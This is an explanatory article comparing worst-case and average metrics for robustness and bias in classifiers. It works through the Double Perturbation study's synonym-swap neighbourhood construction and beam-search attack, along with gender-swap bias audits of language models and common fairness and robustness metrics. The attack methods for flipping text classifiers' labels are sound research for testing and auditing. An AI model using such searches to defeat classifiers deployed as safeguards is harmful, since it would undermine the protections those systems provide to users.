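# One failing example or an average disparity: worst-case and expected-case metrics for robustness and bias in classifiers

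## What is the difference between one failing example and an average disparity?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, banks use them to approve or refuse loans, and websites use them to catch abusive comments. Auditors often look for two faults in these programs. A classifier is *vulnerable* if some small, harmless change to an input changes its decision. It is *biased* if its outputs are higher or lower, on average, for one group of people than for another. One failing example is therefore enough to show vulnerability, while bias in this sense is measured by averaging over many cases. A classifier can have either fault without the other, and the usual measures of the two can rank the same models differently.

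### Scores, labels and swapped words

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It gives each review a score between 0 and 1, which we can usually read as the probability that the review is positive. It then labels the review positive if the score is at or above a threshold, say 0.5, and negative otherwise.

Converting a classifier's scores to labels with a threshold discards information. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) gives the example of a score that drops from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the label. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is five times smaller but does change the label. An auditor may therefore get different results from a metric computed on scores than from one computed on labels.

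Replacing "film" with "movie" in the review "a deep and meaningful film" doesn't change its meaning, so a good classifier should give both versions the same label. A small, specified change like this is called a perturbation. If the altered version gets a different label from the original, that change of label is called a flip. The neighbourhood of a review is the stated set of inputs that count as close to it, such as every sentence made by replacing up to two words with synonyms. For images, a common choice is every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. The auditor has to choose the neighbourhood carefully, because one that is too wide includes reviews that mean something else.

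"He gives a fine performance" and "she gives a fine performance" differ in the gender of the actor. Gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists the main ones in European Union directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. Two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute form a counterfactual pair. Žliobaitė describes a "twin test", in which twins who are alike in everything except gender should receive identical predictions.

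Swapping "film" for "movie" to test robustness and "he" for "she" to test bias are the same operation, but the auditor uses the results differently. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls a model vulnerable if at least one vulnerable example exists, and biased if the expected prediction shifts.

### The two claims in symbols

Write *s*(*x*) for the score of an input *x*, and *f*(*x*) for its label, with *f*(*x*) = 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Write *N*(*x*) for the neighbourhood of *x*. The model is vulnerable at *x* if

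there is some *x*′ in *N*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

For bias, let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be the two members of a counterfactual pair, one for group A and one for group B. The model is biased if

E[ *f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) − *f*(*x*<sub>A</sub>) ] ≠ 0,

where E stands for the mean over some stated distribution of inputs. This mean is the average disparity. It keeps its sign: if 1 is the favourable label, a negative value means that group B does worse. Putting *s* in place of *f* gives the disparity in mean scores instead of the disparity in favourable decisions.

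Auditors often compute an average disparity without counterfactual pairs, by subtracting the approval rate among real members of one group from the rate among real members of the other. Žliobaitė calls this the mean difference. The arithmetic is the same as with pairs, but two real groups may also differ in income, age or schooling, and those differences affect the result. A counterfactual pair holds everything except group membership fixed.

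### What it takes to prove each claim

One flipped label proves that a classifier is vulnerable, regardless of how common such flips are or whether the input was typical. For example, it is enough to show a film review, the version with "movie" in it, and the different labels the classifier gave them.

Disproving it is much harder, because the claim is false only if *every* member of the neighbourhood keeps the original label. Suppose a review has 20 words and each word has five acceptable synonyms. Each position then has six options, so the neighbourhood holds 6<sup>20</sup> sentences, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many for any auditor to run. Random sampling is a poor substitute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would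 have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack is a search procedure that looks for a perturbation that flips the label, and the guide calls robustness a "negative goal" because the person defending a model has to show that no attack succeeds.

Random trials miss so much because almost every random direction leads nowhere near the boundary between the labels, while an attacker needs only one direction that does. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares the size of the smallest change that flips an input's label with the amount of random noise the input can take while its label, with high probability, stays the same. For linear classifiers, which weigh each feature and add up the results, the tolerance for random noise is larger by a factor proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions.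 With 10,000 pixels, √*d* is 100.

The average case, by contrast, can often be evaluated simply by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and averaging, as Carlini and colleagues note. But no single pair can prove or refute an average disparity. If a model refuses a loan to a woman and approves it for an otherwise identical man, that is a flip, and it may be a serious wrong to the woman. The mean could still be zero, because another pair may go the other way. A pair with identical labels doesn't show that the mean is zero either.

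A claim about an average disparity is also statistically less definite than a claim that a failing example exists. A sample mean is almost never exactly zero, so the auditor needs a significance test or a tolerance. Žliobaitė warns that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, and that failing to find one may only mean the sample was small.

### Three lenders

Suppose a lender's model scores each of 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the group label from A to B. A flip favours A if the model approves the application under A and refuses it under B. Here are three possible models.

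| Model | Flips favouring A | Flips favouring B | Existence test | Flip rate | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | Fail | 10% | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 0 | Fail | 5% | 5 points in favour of A |
| Z | 1 | 0 | Fail | 0.1% | 0.1 point in favour of A |

The existence test here checks whether *any* application in the set gets a different decision under the two labels. All three models fail it, so it can't distinguish them. By average disparity, Y is clearly the worst and X looks unbiased. By flip rate, the share of applications with a flip in either direction, X is the worst and Y is second worst. The last two columns use the same counts. The flip rate adds the flips in the two directions, while the average disparity subtracts one from the other, so the disparity can never be larger than the flip rate but can be far smaller.

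None of these rankings is a mistake. Someone who worries that members of group B will find it harder to get credit should object most to Y. Someone who thinks a loan decision should never depend on a group label has a stronger objection to X, where the label changed the decision on 100 applications rather than 50. Someone who insists on zero flips must reject all three, even though Z flips only one application in a thousand.

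The two claims also depend on data in different ways. If the 1,000 applications are a random sample of each lender's business, the usual 95% margin of error on the average disparity is about 2 points for X, 1.4 points for Y and 0.2 points for Z. Y's disparity is clearly real, but Z's could easily be zero or even slightly in favour of B. Z's single flip still conclusively proves the existence claim, regardless of any further data.

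The average disparity also depends on the distribution of applicants. Suppose half of the applicants to X are under 40, all the flips favouring A fall among them, and all the flips favouring B fall among the older half. Each age group has a flip rate of 10%, and the disparities cancel. A second lender buys the same model, but 80% of its applicants are under 40. Its average disparity is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points in favour of A, which is larger than Y's. The model's flip rate is still 10%, and it still fails the existence test.

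Real models show the same split between X and Y. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign an urgency level from 1 to 5 to written descriptions of emergency patients. They used 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes were nearly balanced, with 0.92 against the female version for each one against the male version. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12.0% of pairs, but the ratio was 2.15 to 1 against women. Nemotron therefore changed its answer far more often but had a smaller net tilt, roughly 2 pairs in 100 against men, compared with 4 in 100 against women for DeepSeek.

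Young and Matthews had also set thresholds for passing in advance. With the standard prompt, all five models passed on group rates because the shares of women and men who received one of the two most urgent levels differed by less than 5 percentage points. All five failed on flips because their flip rates were above the 5% that the study allowed for chance variation.

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, found something similar in fact-checking and call the two patterns "instability" and "directionality". They asked six language models whether political statements were true or false and varied only the gender in the speaker's job title. Llama-3.2 3B was the least stable, with a different verdict on 23.6% of statements when the title changed from male to female. Two other models, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, showed the strongest directionality, more often labelling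 a statement false when the speaker was a man.

A high flip rate on counterfactual pairs may have little to do with the protected attribute, though. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 flipped 14.9% of the time. When they left gender unchanged and paraphrased a sentence in each question instead, the answers flipped 14.1% of the time, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Lender X's model could be similarly unstable, with decisions that flip when anything in the application changes, including the group label. To attribute the flips to the label, an auditor needs to know how often a harmless edit of about the same size would have flipped the decision.

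### Why robustness and fairness research took different forms

Research on robustness grew out of computer security, where somebody is trying to make the system fail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were already misspelling the words that gave them away and padding their emails with innocent ones. When filters improved, spammers put the text inside images, and when filters could read images, they added visual noise. A filter's average performance on last month's mail is a poor guide to how it will do against spammers, because they choose the input and will go on using whatever works. Robustness researchers therefore tend to assume a strong opponent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives testing against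 "worst-case adversaries" as the main reason to study attackers who know everything about a model.

Much of fairness research descends instead from the statistics of discrimination. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) begins with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which educational and employment tests came under public scrutiny. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, proposed that a test is biased against or towards a subgroup if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members. Every test misjudges some people, so one misjudged student doesn't show that the test is biased; there has to be a pattern of errors across the group. Cleary's criterion is more demanding than a comparison of group means because it measures errors in predicting a real outcome, such as college grades. According to Žliobaitė, the most popular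 measure in early machine learning work on discrimination was the simpler mean difference.

The division between robustness and fairness research was never complete. Some robustness research measures the effects of random noise, and one branch of fairness research, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar outcomes, as Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) explain in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. But the two fields' habits differ even when they use the same technique. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems on 8,640 sentences written to expose differences by gender and race. They looked for a tendency across the sentences, rather than for the one sentence that broke each system, as an attacker would have, and found that more than 75% of the systems tended to give higher intensity scores to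 sentences about one gender or race.

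## What did a study that used both tests find?

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness by looking for single failures and bias by taking averages, and they used the same procedure to make the test sentences for both. Their classifiers label one-sentence film reviews positive or negative. The study appeared in June 2021, and its classifiers were small even then. The largest was BERT-base, from 2018. The success rates below therefore describe an older generation of models, though an auditor could run the same procedure on any classifier that returns a score.

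### Making the test sentences

The usual robustness test takes each review in a test set and checks whether swapping in synonyms flips its label. A classifier may pass on "a deep and meaningful film" and still fail on a similar sentence that isn't in the test set. Zhang and colleagues call the usual test "first-order", and their "second-order" test also covers sentences near the test set. They had a similar concern about measuring bias, because a test set may contain only two or three reviews with the word "actor", too few for a stable average.

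Their method, double perturbation, changes each review in two steps. The first step builds a neighbourhood, a set of fairly natural sentences that differ from the original in at most *k* words. It uses a masked language model, a network that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The program hides one word of the review, collects up to 20 of the model's most likely predictions, drops any that are less than about a twentieth as probable as the best one, and makes a new sentence from each of the rest. It does this for every position in the review, then repeats the process on the new sentences.

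The second step makes one fixed word swap, *p*, in a constructed sentence *x*, such as "film" to "movie" for robustness or "actor" to "actress" for bias. The sentence after the swap is written *x* ⊕ *p*. The test compares *x* with *x* ⊕ *p*, and neither with the original review, so *x* can differ in meaning from the original. One review in the study complains of a "bad high school production of grease". The program changed "grease" to "musicals", and a robustly trained classifier then labelled the sentence negative with "bad" and positive with "unhealthy" in its place. Zhang and colleagues call a sentence whose label flips after the swap a vulnerable example.

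### Searching for a flip

For each review, the program first picks one pair of synonyms from a fixed list, the pair whose words the classifier scores most differently on their own. It then looks for a neighbour of the review in which swapping one synonym for the other flips the label.

With *k* = 2, the program can check every neighbour. A 20-word review with 20 candidates for each position has up to 76,000 neighbours with exactly two changes. With six changes, it has up to about 2.5 trillion, so for *k* = 6 Zhang and colleagues used a beam search, which changes one word at a time, keeps the 20 most promising sentences after each round, and stops when it finds a flip. For the same review, it would build at most about 40,000 sentences.

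The most promising sentences are those with the lowest value of the loss

*L* = −log(1 − *s*<sub>min</sub>) − log(*s*<sub>max</sub>),

where *s*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>max</sub> are the lower and higher of the two scores, before and after the swap. If both scores are 0.9, the loss is 2.41. If both are 0.5, it falls to 1.39, and with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 it is only 0.21. The search can therefore make progress in two ways, by moving to sentences that the classifier is unsure about or by pushing the two scores apart.

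### Robust training gave limited protection

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers and versions trained to be robust to synonym swaps. Three of the robust classifiers used a training method that other researchers had developed, and the robust Transformer used one that three of the study's five authors had helped develop. Roughly, both methods calculate how far the score could move under any allowed combination of swaps, and train the network to keep the label correct even at the worst end of that range. The new test used the same synonym list as the training, so the robust classifiers faced no unfamiliar kind of swap.

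The table gives the percentage of reviews on which each attack succeeded against the robust classifiers. The genetic attack and BAE are ordinary attacks, which start from a test review and try to flip that review's own label. The last three columns come from double perturbation. All the figures cover 872 reviews from SST-2, a standard collection, except those for the genetic attack, which Zhang and colleagues ran on only 100 reviews because it was slow.

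| Robust classifier | Genetic attack | BAE | Exhaustive search, *k* = 2 | Beam search, *k* = 6 | Random changes, up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 28.0 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 88.4 | 18.8 |
| CNN | 23.0 | 64.4 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 22.3 |
| LSTM | 24.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| Transformer | 56.0 | 71.6 | 91.2 | 96.2 | 25.1 |

The bag-of-words model ignores word order, and the other three models are neural networks that use it in different ways. On the robust CNN and Transformer, beam search found a vulnerable example for about 96% of reviews, while the ordinary attacks succeeded on between 23.0% and 71.6%. Beam search needed to change only 1.3 words on average before making the swap. On the ordinary classifiers, it succeeded for 98.0% to 99.8% of reviews.

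The robust LSTM did noticeably better. Beam search succeeded against it on 77.5% of reviews, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary LSTM, and had to change 1.8 words on average. Robust training therefore gave some protection beyond the test set, but the amount depended on the type of network.

Beam search has many more chances to succeed than the genetic attack. The genetic attack must flip the label of a given review while roughly preserving its meaning, whereas beam search may first move to a different review and then needs only one swap to flip the label. The gap between 23.0% and 96.0% on the CNN therefore doesn't mean that one attack is four times as good as the other.

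Some of the flips are also not errors, because the swap changed the meaning of the sentence. The synonym list pairs "fans" with "stalkers" and "career" with "quarry". Zhang and colleagues had three people judge the sentiment of the sentences from 100 successful attacks. The judgement stayed the same after the swap in 85% of the original reviews and 71% of the vulnerable examples. A pair counted as the same only if both versions were clearly positive or both clearly negative, so some of the remaining 29% may be neutral sentences. If the 71% figure holds for the robust CNN, the search found a sentence whose clear sentiment stays the same after the swap for roughly 68% of reviews, rather than 96%, which is still a high rate. The judges also found the constructed sentences nearly as natural as the originals, rating them 3.63 out of 5 against 3.87.

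A more basic difficulty is that the search can move a review towards the threshold, where a small change in score can flip the label. The robust CNN gave "a tender, heartfelt family drama" a 90% probability of being positive. Beam search turned it into "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama", which lowered the probability to 60%, and replacing "heartfelt" with "deepest" then made the label negative. In all 14 vulnerable examples that Zhang and colleagues print for this classifier, the scores before and after the swap lie between 0.34 and 0.65. Almost any classifier will have sentences like these nearby, unless its score never responds to the swap.

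The study's examples from the ordinary LSTM include much worse failures. The model was 94% confident that "the movie is just a pretty old monster" was negative, and 94% confident that the same sentence with "longtime" in place of "old" was positive. The attack success rate counts this failure and the funeral drama as one success each.

### Averaging over gender swaps

For bias, Zhang and colleagues kept the neighbourhood but dropped the search. They used pairs such as "he" and "she", and blocked the masked language model from adding other gendered words. They then averaged the change in score:

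*B*(*p*, *k*) = E[ *s*(*x* ⊕ *p*) − *s*(*x*) ],

where the mean runs over all the sentences within *k* changes of the test reviews. This is an average disparity in scores. With pairs in the order male, female, a positive value means that the classifier tends to score a sentence higher when it mentions a woman.

They measured *B* for an LSTM. To make the test demanding, they kept only reviews in which the gender swap moved the score by less than 0.005, so the remaining test set showed almost no bias. This left 34 sentences across all the word pairs. They then made up to three changes to each sentence, which produced 2,317,635 sentences, a random sample of an even larger neighbourhood. In this larger set, most pairs showed a clear positive bias.

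For "actor" and "actress", the average even changed sign, from slightly negative on the two original sentences to positive on the 141,780 constructed from them. The filter had already forced the first average to within half a percentage point of zero, so the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The unfiltered test set gives better evidence of the bias, because the same LSTM favoured most of the female words there. Zhang and colleagues had filtered out the visible signs of this known bias, and their method still detected it. In a thesis on the same work, *On the Robustness of Robustness and Counterfactual Bias Evaluation*, Zhang describes this as revealing bias "even if the test set is adversarially chosen".

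Zhang and colleagues also trained a second LSTM on extra copies of the reviews with male and female words exchanged. Its accuracy was 82.45%, almost the same as the first LSTM's 82.9%, and its bias was smaller but still present. They suspect that the exchange was imperfect, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his" and a simple word list can't always give the right replacement.

Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowered the LSTM's scores. Zhang and colleagues traced this apparent bias against straight people to the phrase "straight to video", a common insult in film reviews. Of the 89 training reviews containing "straight", 71 were negative. The swap had changed the sense of a word as well as the group, so averaging over more sentences would have made the result more precise without removing the problem.

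### The tests they did not run

Zhang and colleagues didn't report an existence test for bias or an average for robustness.

Their printed examples show that the LSTM fails an existence test for gender. One constructed sentence, about a romantic comedy and a "cheap shot across the phone line", is classified as negative with "boy" and positive with "girl". Of the 30 constructed sentences they print for "boy" and "girl" and for "actor" and "actress", four flip, all towards positive for the female word. We cannot estimate how often the classifier fails from these 30 printed examples.

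For robustness, the last column of the table is the closest thing to an average. Zhang and colleagues included random changes to show that beam search was useful, but the results also give a rough idea of how common the failures are. On the robust CNN, random changes to the words around the swap produced a vulnerable example for 22.3% of reviews, compared with 96.0% for beam search. The lower number is more relevant to someone who cares about ordinary users rather than attackers. However, it is still a share of reviews and doesn't measure how far the score usually moves.

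The two halves of the study can't be compared directly. The robustness test used labels and up to six changes, while the bias test used scores and up to three. The two tests also used LSTMs of different sizes, and the bias test covered no other type of network. The study therefore can't show whether the two criteria would rank the same classifiers differently.

It also lacks a baseline for the gender swaps. Zhang and colleagues could have swapped "film" for "movie" in the same neighbourhoods and compared the size of the effects. When Yang and colleagues later made this kind of comparison on short biographies labelled by occupation, they still found a clear gender bias in one direction, so a baseline doesn't account for every measured bias. The signed average in the 2021 study is also partly protected from random effects, because shifts in random directions tend to cancel.

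### Whose average is it?

*B* gives every constructed sentence the same weight, regardless of how often anyone would write it. A guess counts as much as the best guess even if it is only a twentieth as probable. Long reviews also count for far more than short ones. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words from a 20-word review but only 120 from a 10-word review, so if each position has the same number of candidates, the longer review contributes more than nine times as many three-change sentences. A random sample would keep that imbalance unless the auditor corrected for it.

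The large counts can also give a false sense of precision. The 141,780 sentences about actors and actresses were all derived from two reviews and share most of their words with one or the other. They estimate the average around those two reviews very precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about film reviews in general. An auditor interested in film reviews in general would do better with 200 unrelated originals and a few hundred neighbours of each.

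Zhang and colleagues argued that the neighbourhood doesn't add a bias of its own. The masked language model may well put stereotyped words such as "doctor" or "driving" around "he", but *B* depends only on the difference between the scores for two versions of the same sentence, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. They added that the program building the neighbourhood uses no information about the classifier's task, so it is unlikely to push the two scores in different directions.

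The cancellation argument works if the swap has the same effect in every context. If the effect varies, the average depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose changing "he" to "she" raises the score by 4 points in sentences about cooking and lowers it by 4 points in sentences about driving. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero. If the masked language model generates a driving context for "he" three times out of four, the average becomes −2 points, although the classifier hasn't changed. This can happen even if the program uses no information about the classifier.

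The design makes such a tilt more likely because it starts only from sentences containing the first, male word of each pair. The masked language model picks words that sound natural around "he", and the method doesn't check whether they sound equally natural around "she". An auditor could test for this by also starting from reviews that contain "she" and making the reverse swap. If the two averages are not roughly equal and opposite, the choice of starting sentences is affecting the result.

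Later evidence on this point is mixed. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret gendered pronouns, compared accuracy on original sentences with accuracy on automatically gender-swapped versions and found no systematic bias towards either. But people had checked the swapped sentences, and the result concerns one dataset. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues inserted racial adjectives into sentence templates. Most of the sentiment classifiers they trained mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentence said "White" than they did for other groups on average. The researchers hypothesise that this happens because English writers usually mention race only when a person isn't white, which makes "a White cartoonist" an unusual phrase. If so, unusual wording can look like bias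 against a group, and the risk is greater for racial adjectives than for "he" and "she", which are both ordinary words.

### What later researchers kept

Two 2022 studies support the original worry about small test sets. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took seven sentence templates from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test of sentiment systems and reworded them in 40 ways that kept the content similar. The gender bias result changed for 13 of the 40. Nine rewordings made a significant bias disappear, three made one appear, and one reversed the direction of the bias.

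In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, which shares an author with the 2021 work, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that rewording can also change which model looks worse. They measured how often swapping a pronoun's gender changed a model's answer about whom the pronoun referred to. On the original sentences, the base version of the UnifiedQA model changed its answer in 16.7% of pairs and the large version in 15.4%. When they added an irrelevant clause after the occupation, such as "who just returned from the beach", the figures were 14.8% and 23.5%.

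Research on guaranteed robustness has mostly kept the first-order definition. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both aim to certify that a classifier's label stays the same under every combination of synonym substitutions in a given input. Neither definition covers sentences one or two words away from that input, where Zhang and colleagues found most of their failures. Larger models can still be sensitive to word substitutions. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a language model's classification of an airline's response to delays changed from positive to mixed when "polite" replaced "thoughtful".

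The two-step design has had more success in bias testing. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a language model responds without bias to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. According to *Lumos* (2025), the program draws a random opening passage, adds it to both prompts in a pair, and compares the responses. Like the 2021 neighbourhood, the opening passage varies the context while keeping it the same for both groups. The result is a probability over a stated distribution of prompts, which makes the weighting more explicit than a count of constructed sentences does.

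*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training methods such as reinforcement learning improved a model's answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. A method that scored matched prompts together narrowed those differences and preserved overall quality.

Rewording the prompt is still a useful check on current models, although it doesn't always uncover a hidden bias. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two commercial models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, by having them rate the people of 500 locations on qualities such as intelligence. Four rewordings of the prompt gave no sign that either model was less biased under the original wording. In every version but one, Luna's intelligence ratings tended to be lower where infant mortality was higher. The exception used place names and a reversed scale, and its correlation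 was −0.01, so an auditor who had tried only that version would have missed the pattern.

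## Where do common metrics take a maximum and where do they take a mean?

Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst sentence near each review, but the 96.0% success rate they reported for the robust CNN is an average over 872 reviews. Most named metrics mix maximums and means like this. A metric can combine results at up to three levels: over the perturbations of one input, over the test inputs, and over groups of people. At each level it takes a mean or a maximum (or a minimum, for something like accuracy where low is bad). A metric built from differences also keeps or drops their signs.

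Suppose an auditor tests a toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive a comment is, on three comments that mention group A. The auditor replaces group A with groups B, C and D and records how many points each swap adds to the score.

| Comment | A to B | A to C | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

The mean of the nine changes is 0.7 points, or 5.1 if the auditor ignores their signs. The largest change for each comment, again ignoring signs, averages 8.7 across the three comments. The largest column mean is 2, and the largest single change is 10.

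Averaging over comments first lets opposite changes cancel before the auditor looks for the worst swap. Taking the maximum first allows each comment to have a different worst swap, so the mean of the maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of the means.

The next table lists some common metrics in this form. *y* is the correct label, **1**{…} is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E<sub>*g*</sub> is the mean over the inputs in group *g*.

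| Metric | Formula | Over perturbations | Over inputs | Over groups | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence test | max<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*x*′∈*N*(*x*)</sub> **1**{*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)} | Maximum | Maximum | – | – |
| Attack success rate, for a perfect attack | E[ max<sub>*x*′∈*N*(*x*)</sub> **1**{*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)} ] | Maximum | Mean | – | – |
| Robust accuracy | E[ min<sub>*x*′∈*N*(*x*)</sub> **1**{*f*(*x*′) = *y*} ] | Minimum | Mean | – | – |
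| Accuracy on corrupted inputs | E[ mean<sub>*x*′</sub> **1**{*f*(*x*′) = *y*} ] | Mean | Mean | – | – |
| Worst-group accuracy | min<sub>*g*</sub> E<sub>*g*</sub>[ **1**{*f*(*x*) = *y*} ] | – | Mean | Minimum | – |
| Average disparity | E[ *s*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) − *s*(*x*<sub>A</sub>) ] | One swap | Mean | – | Kept |
| Absolute gap | E[ ∣*s*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) − *s*(*x*<sub>A</sub>)∣ ] | One swap | Mean | – | Dropped |
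| Flip rate on counterfactual pairs | E[ **1**{*f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) ≠ *f*(*x*<sub>A</sub>)} ] | One swap | Mean | – | Dropped |

The causal discrimination score, a fairness metric, is also a mean over inputs, the fraction for which changing a protected attribute can flip the label. Other metrics replace the mean or the maximum with a quantile or with the average of the worst few percent.

### Robustness metrics

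Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public ranking of image classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines the opposite quantity, robust error, as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 if any nearby input is misclassified. Robust error therefore takes a maximum over the perturbations of each input and then a mean over inputs, so an image with one misclassified neighbour counts the same as an image with millions.

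Attack success rate is roughly the complement of robust accuracy, but as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out, the two add up to 100% only if the model makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. A leading 2021 model in the *RobustBench* ranking labelled 92.23% of small photographs correctly, and 66.56% when an attacker could alter each pixel slightly. It therefore failed on 33.4% of the photographs under attack, including the 7.8% it mislabelled without any attack. The attacks turned a correct label into a wrong one for 25.7% of all the photographs, or 27.8% of those the model had labelled correctly. An auditor comparing success rates needs to know which of these numbers each study reports.

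The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Enlarging the neighbourhood can't lower the maximum, so robust accuracy can't rise as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size rather than reporting it at a single size.

Testers who run several attacks also have to combine the results. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of images, with no overlap. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on 60%. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for reporting the average. Their own test runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, so an image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

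Some robustness metrics take only means. For ordinary image damage such as noise or blur, the same ranking averages accuracy over the images and over the types and severities of damage, because nobody is choosing the damage to fool the classifier.

### Taking the worst group

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest mean accuracy of any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

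The choice of metric can decide which model looks better. Sagawa and colleagues trained two more hair classifiers with a strong penalty that stopped them from fitting the training data perfectly. One minimised the average loss and had an average accuracy of 95.8%, but only 37.8% in the worst group. The other minimised the worst group's loss. Its average accuracy was 2.3 points lower, at 93.5%, and its worst-group accuracy was 48.9 points higher, at 86.7%.

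Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy a model can have on any mixture of the groups, because that average is a weighted mean of its accuracies on each group. A lender who doesn't know the future mix of applicants can therefore treat worst-group accuracy as a floor, as long as the kinds of applicants within each group don't change much. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably.

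A maximum over groups is also sensitive to chance. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true accuracy of 90%, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 9 points on average from random variation alone. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the usual summaries of differences between groups are too high in finite samples, especially when some groups are small. Even the mean absolute distance from the overall average is too high, because random errors can't cancel once their signs are dropped. On a real dataset, the usual estimates indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but a corrected estimate did not.

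Averaging over groups can hide a large gap that affects only one of them. If one group out of ten has a gap of 20 points and the others have none, the mean gap is 2 points. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, call such results diluted and recommend reporting the figure for each group. They also found that two influential metrics add up the groups' gaps without dividing by the number of groups. If every group has a gap of 2 points, the total is 6 for three groups and 20 for ten, although each group's gap is the same.

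*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses the generalised mean to describe most ways of combining groups. The formula is ((1/*n*) Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where the *v*<sub>*i*</sub> are the *n* groups' gaps. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and the result approaches the maximum as *p* grows. For the ten groups with a single gap of 20 points, *p* = 2 gives 6.3.

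### Individual fairness has no average in it

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted a guarantee for each person rather than for each group. Their definition, individual fairness, starts from a distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) between any two people, which is close to 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. The classifier *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if

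*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x*′)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′) for every pair of people *x* and *x*′,

where *D* is the distance between their two sets of probabilities. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, *D* can simply be the difference between the two chances of approval. Two applicants who are 0.05 apart may then differ in their chances by at most 5 percentage points.

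The condition is an existence test over pairs of people, who may differ in anything, including income or age.

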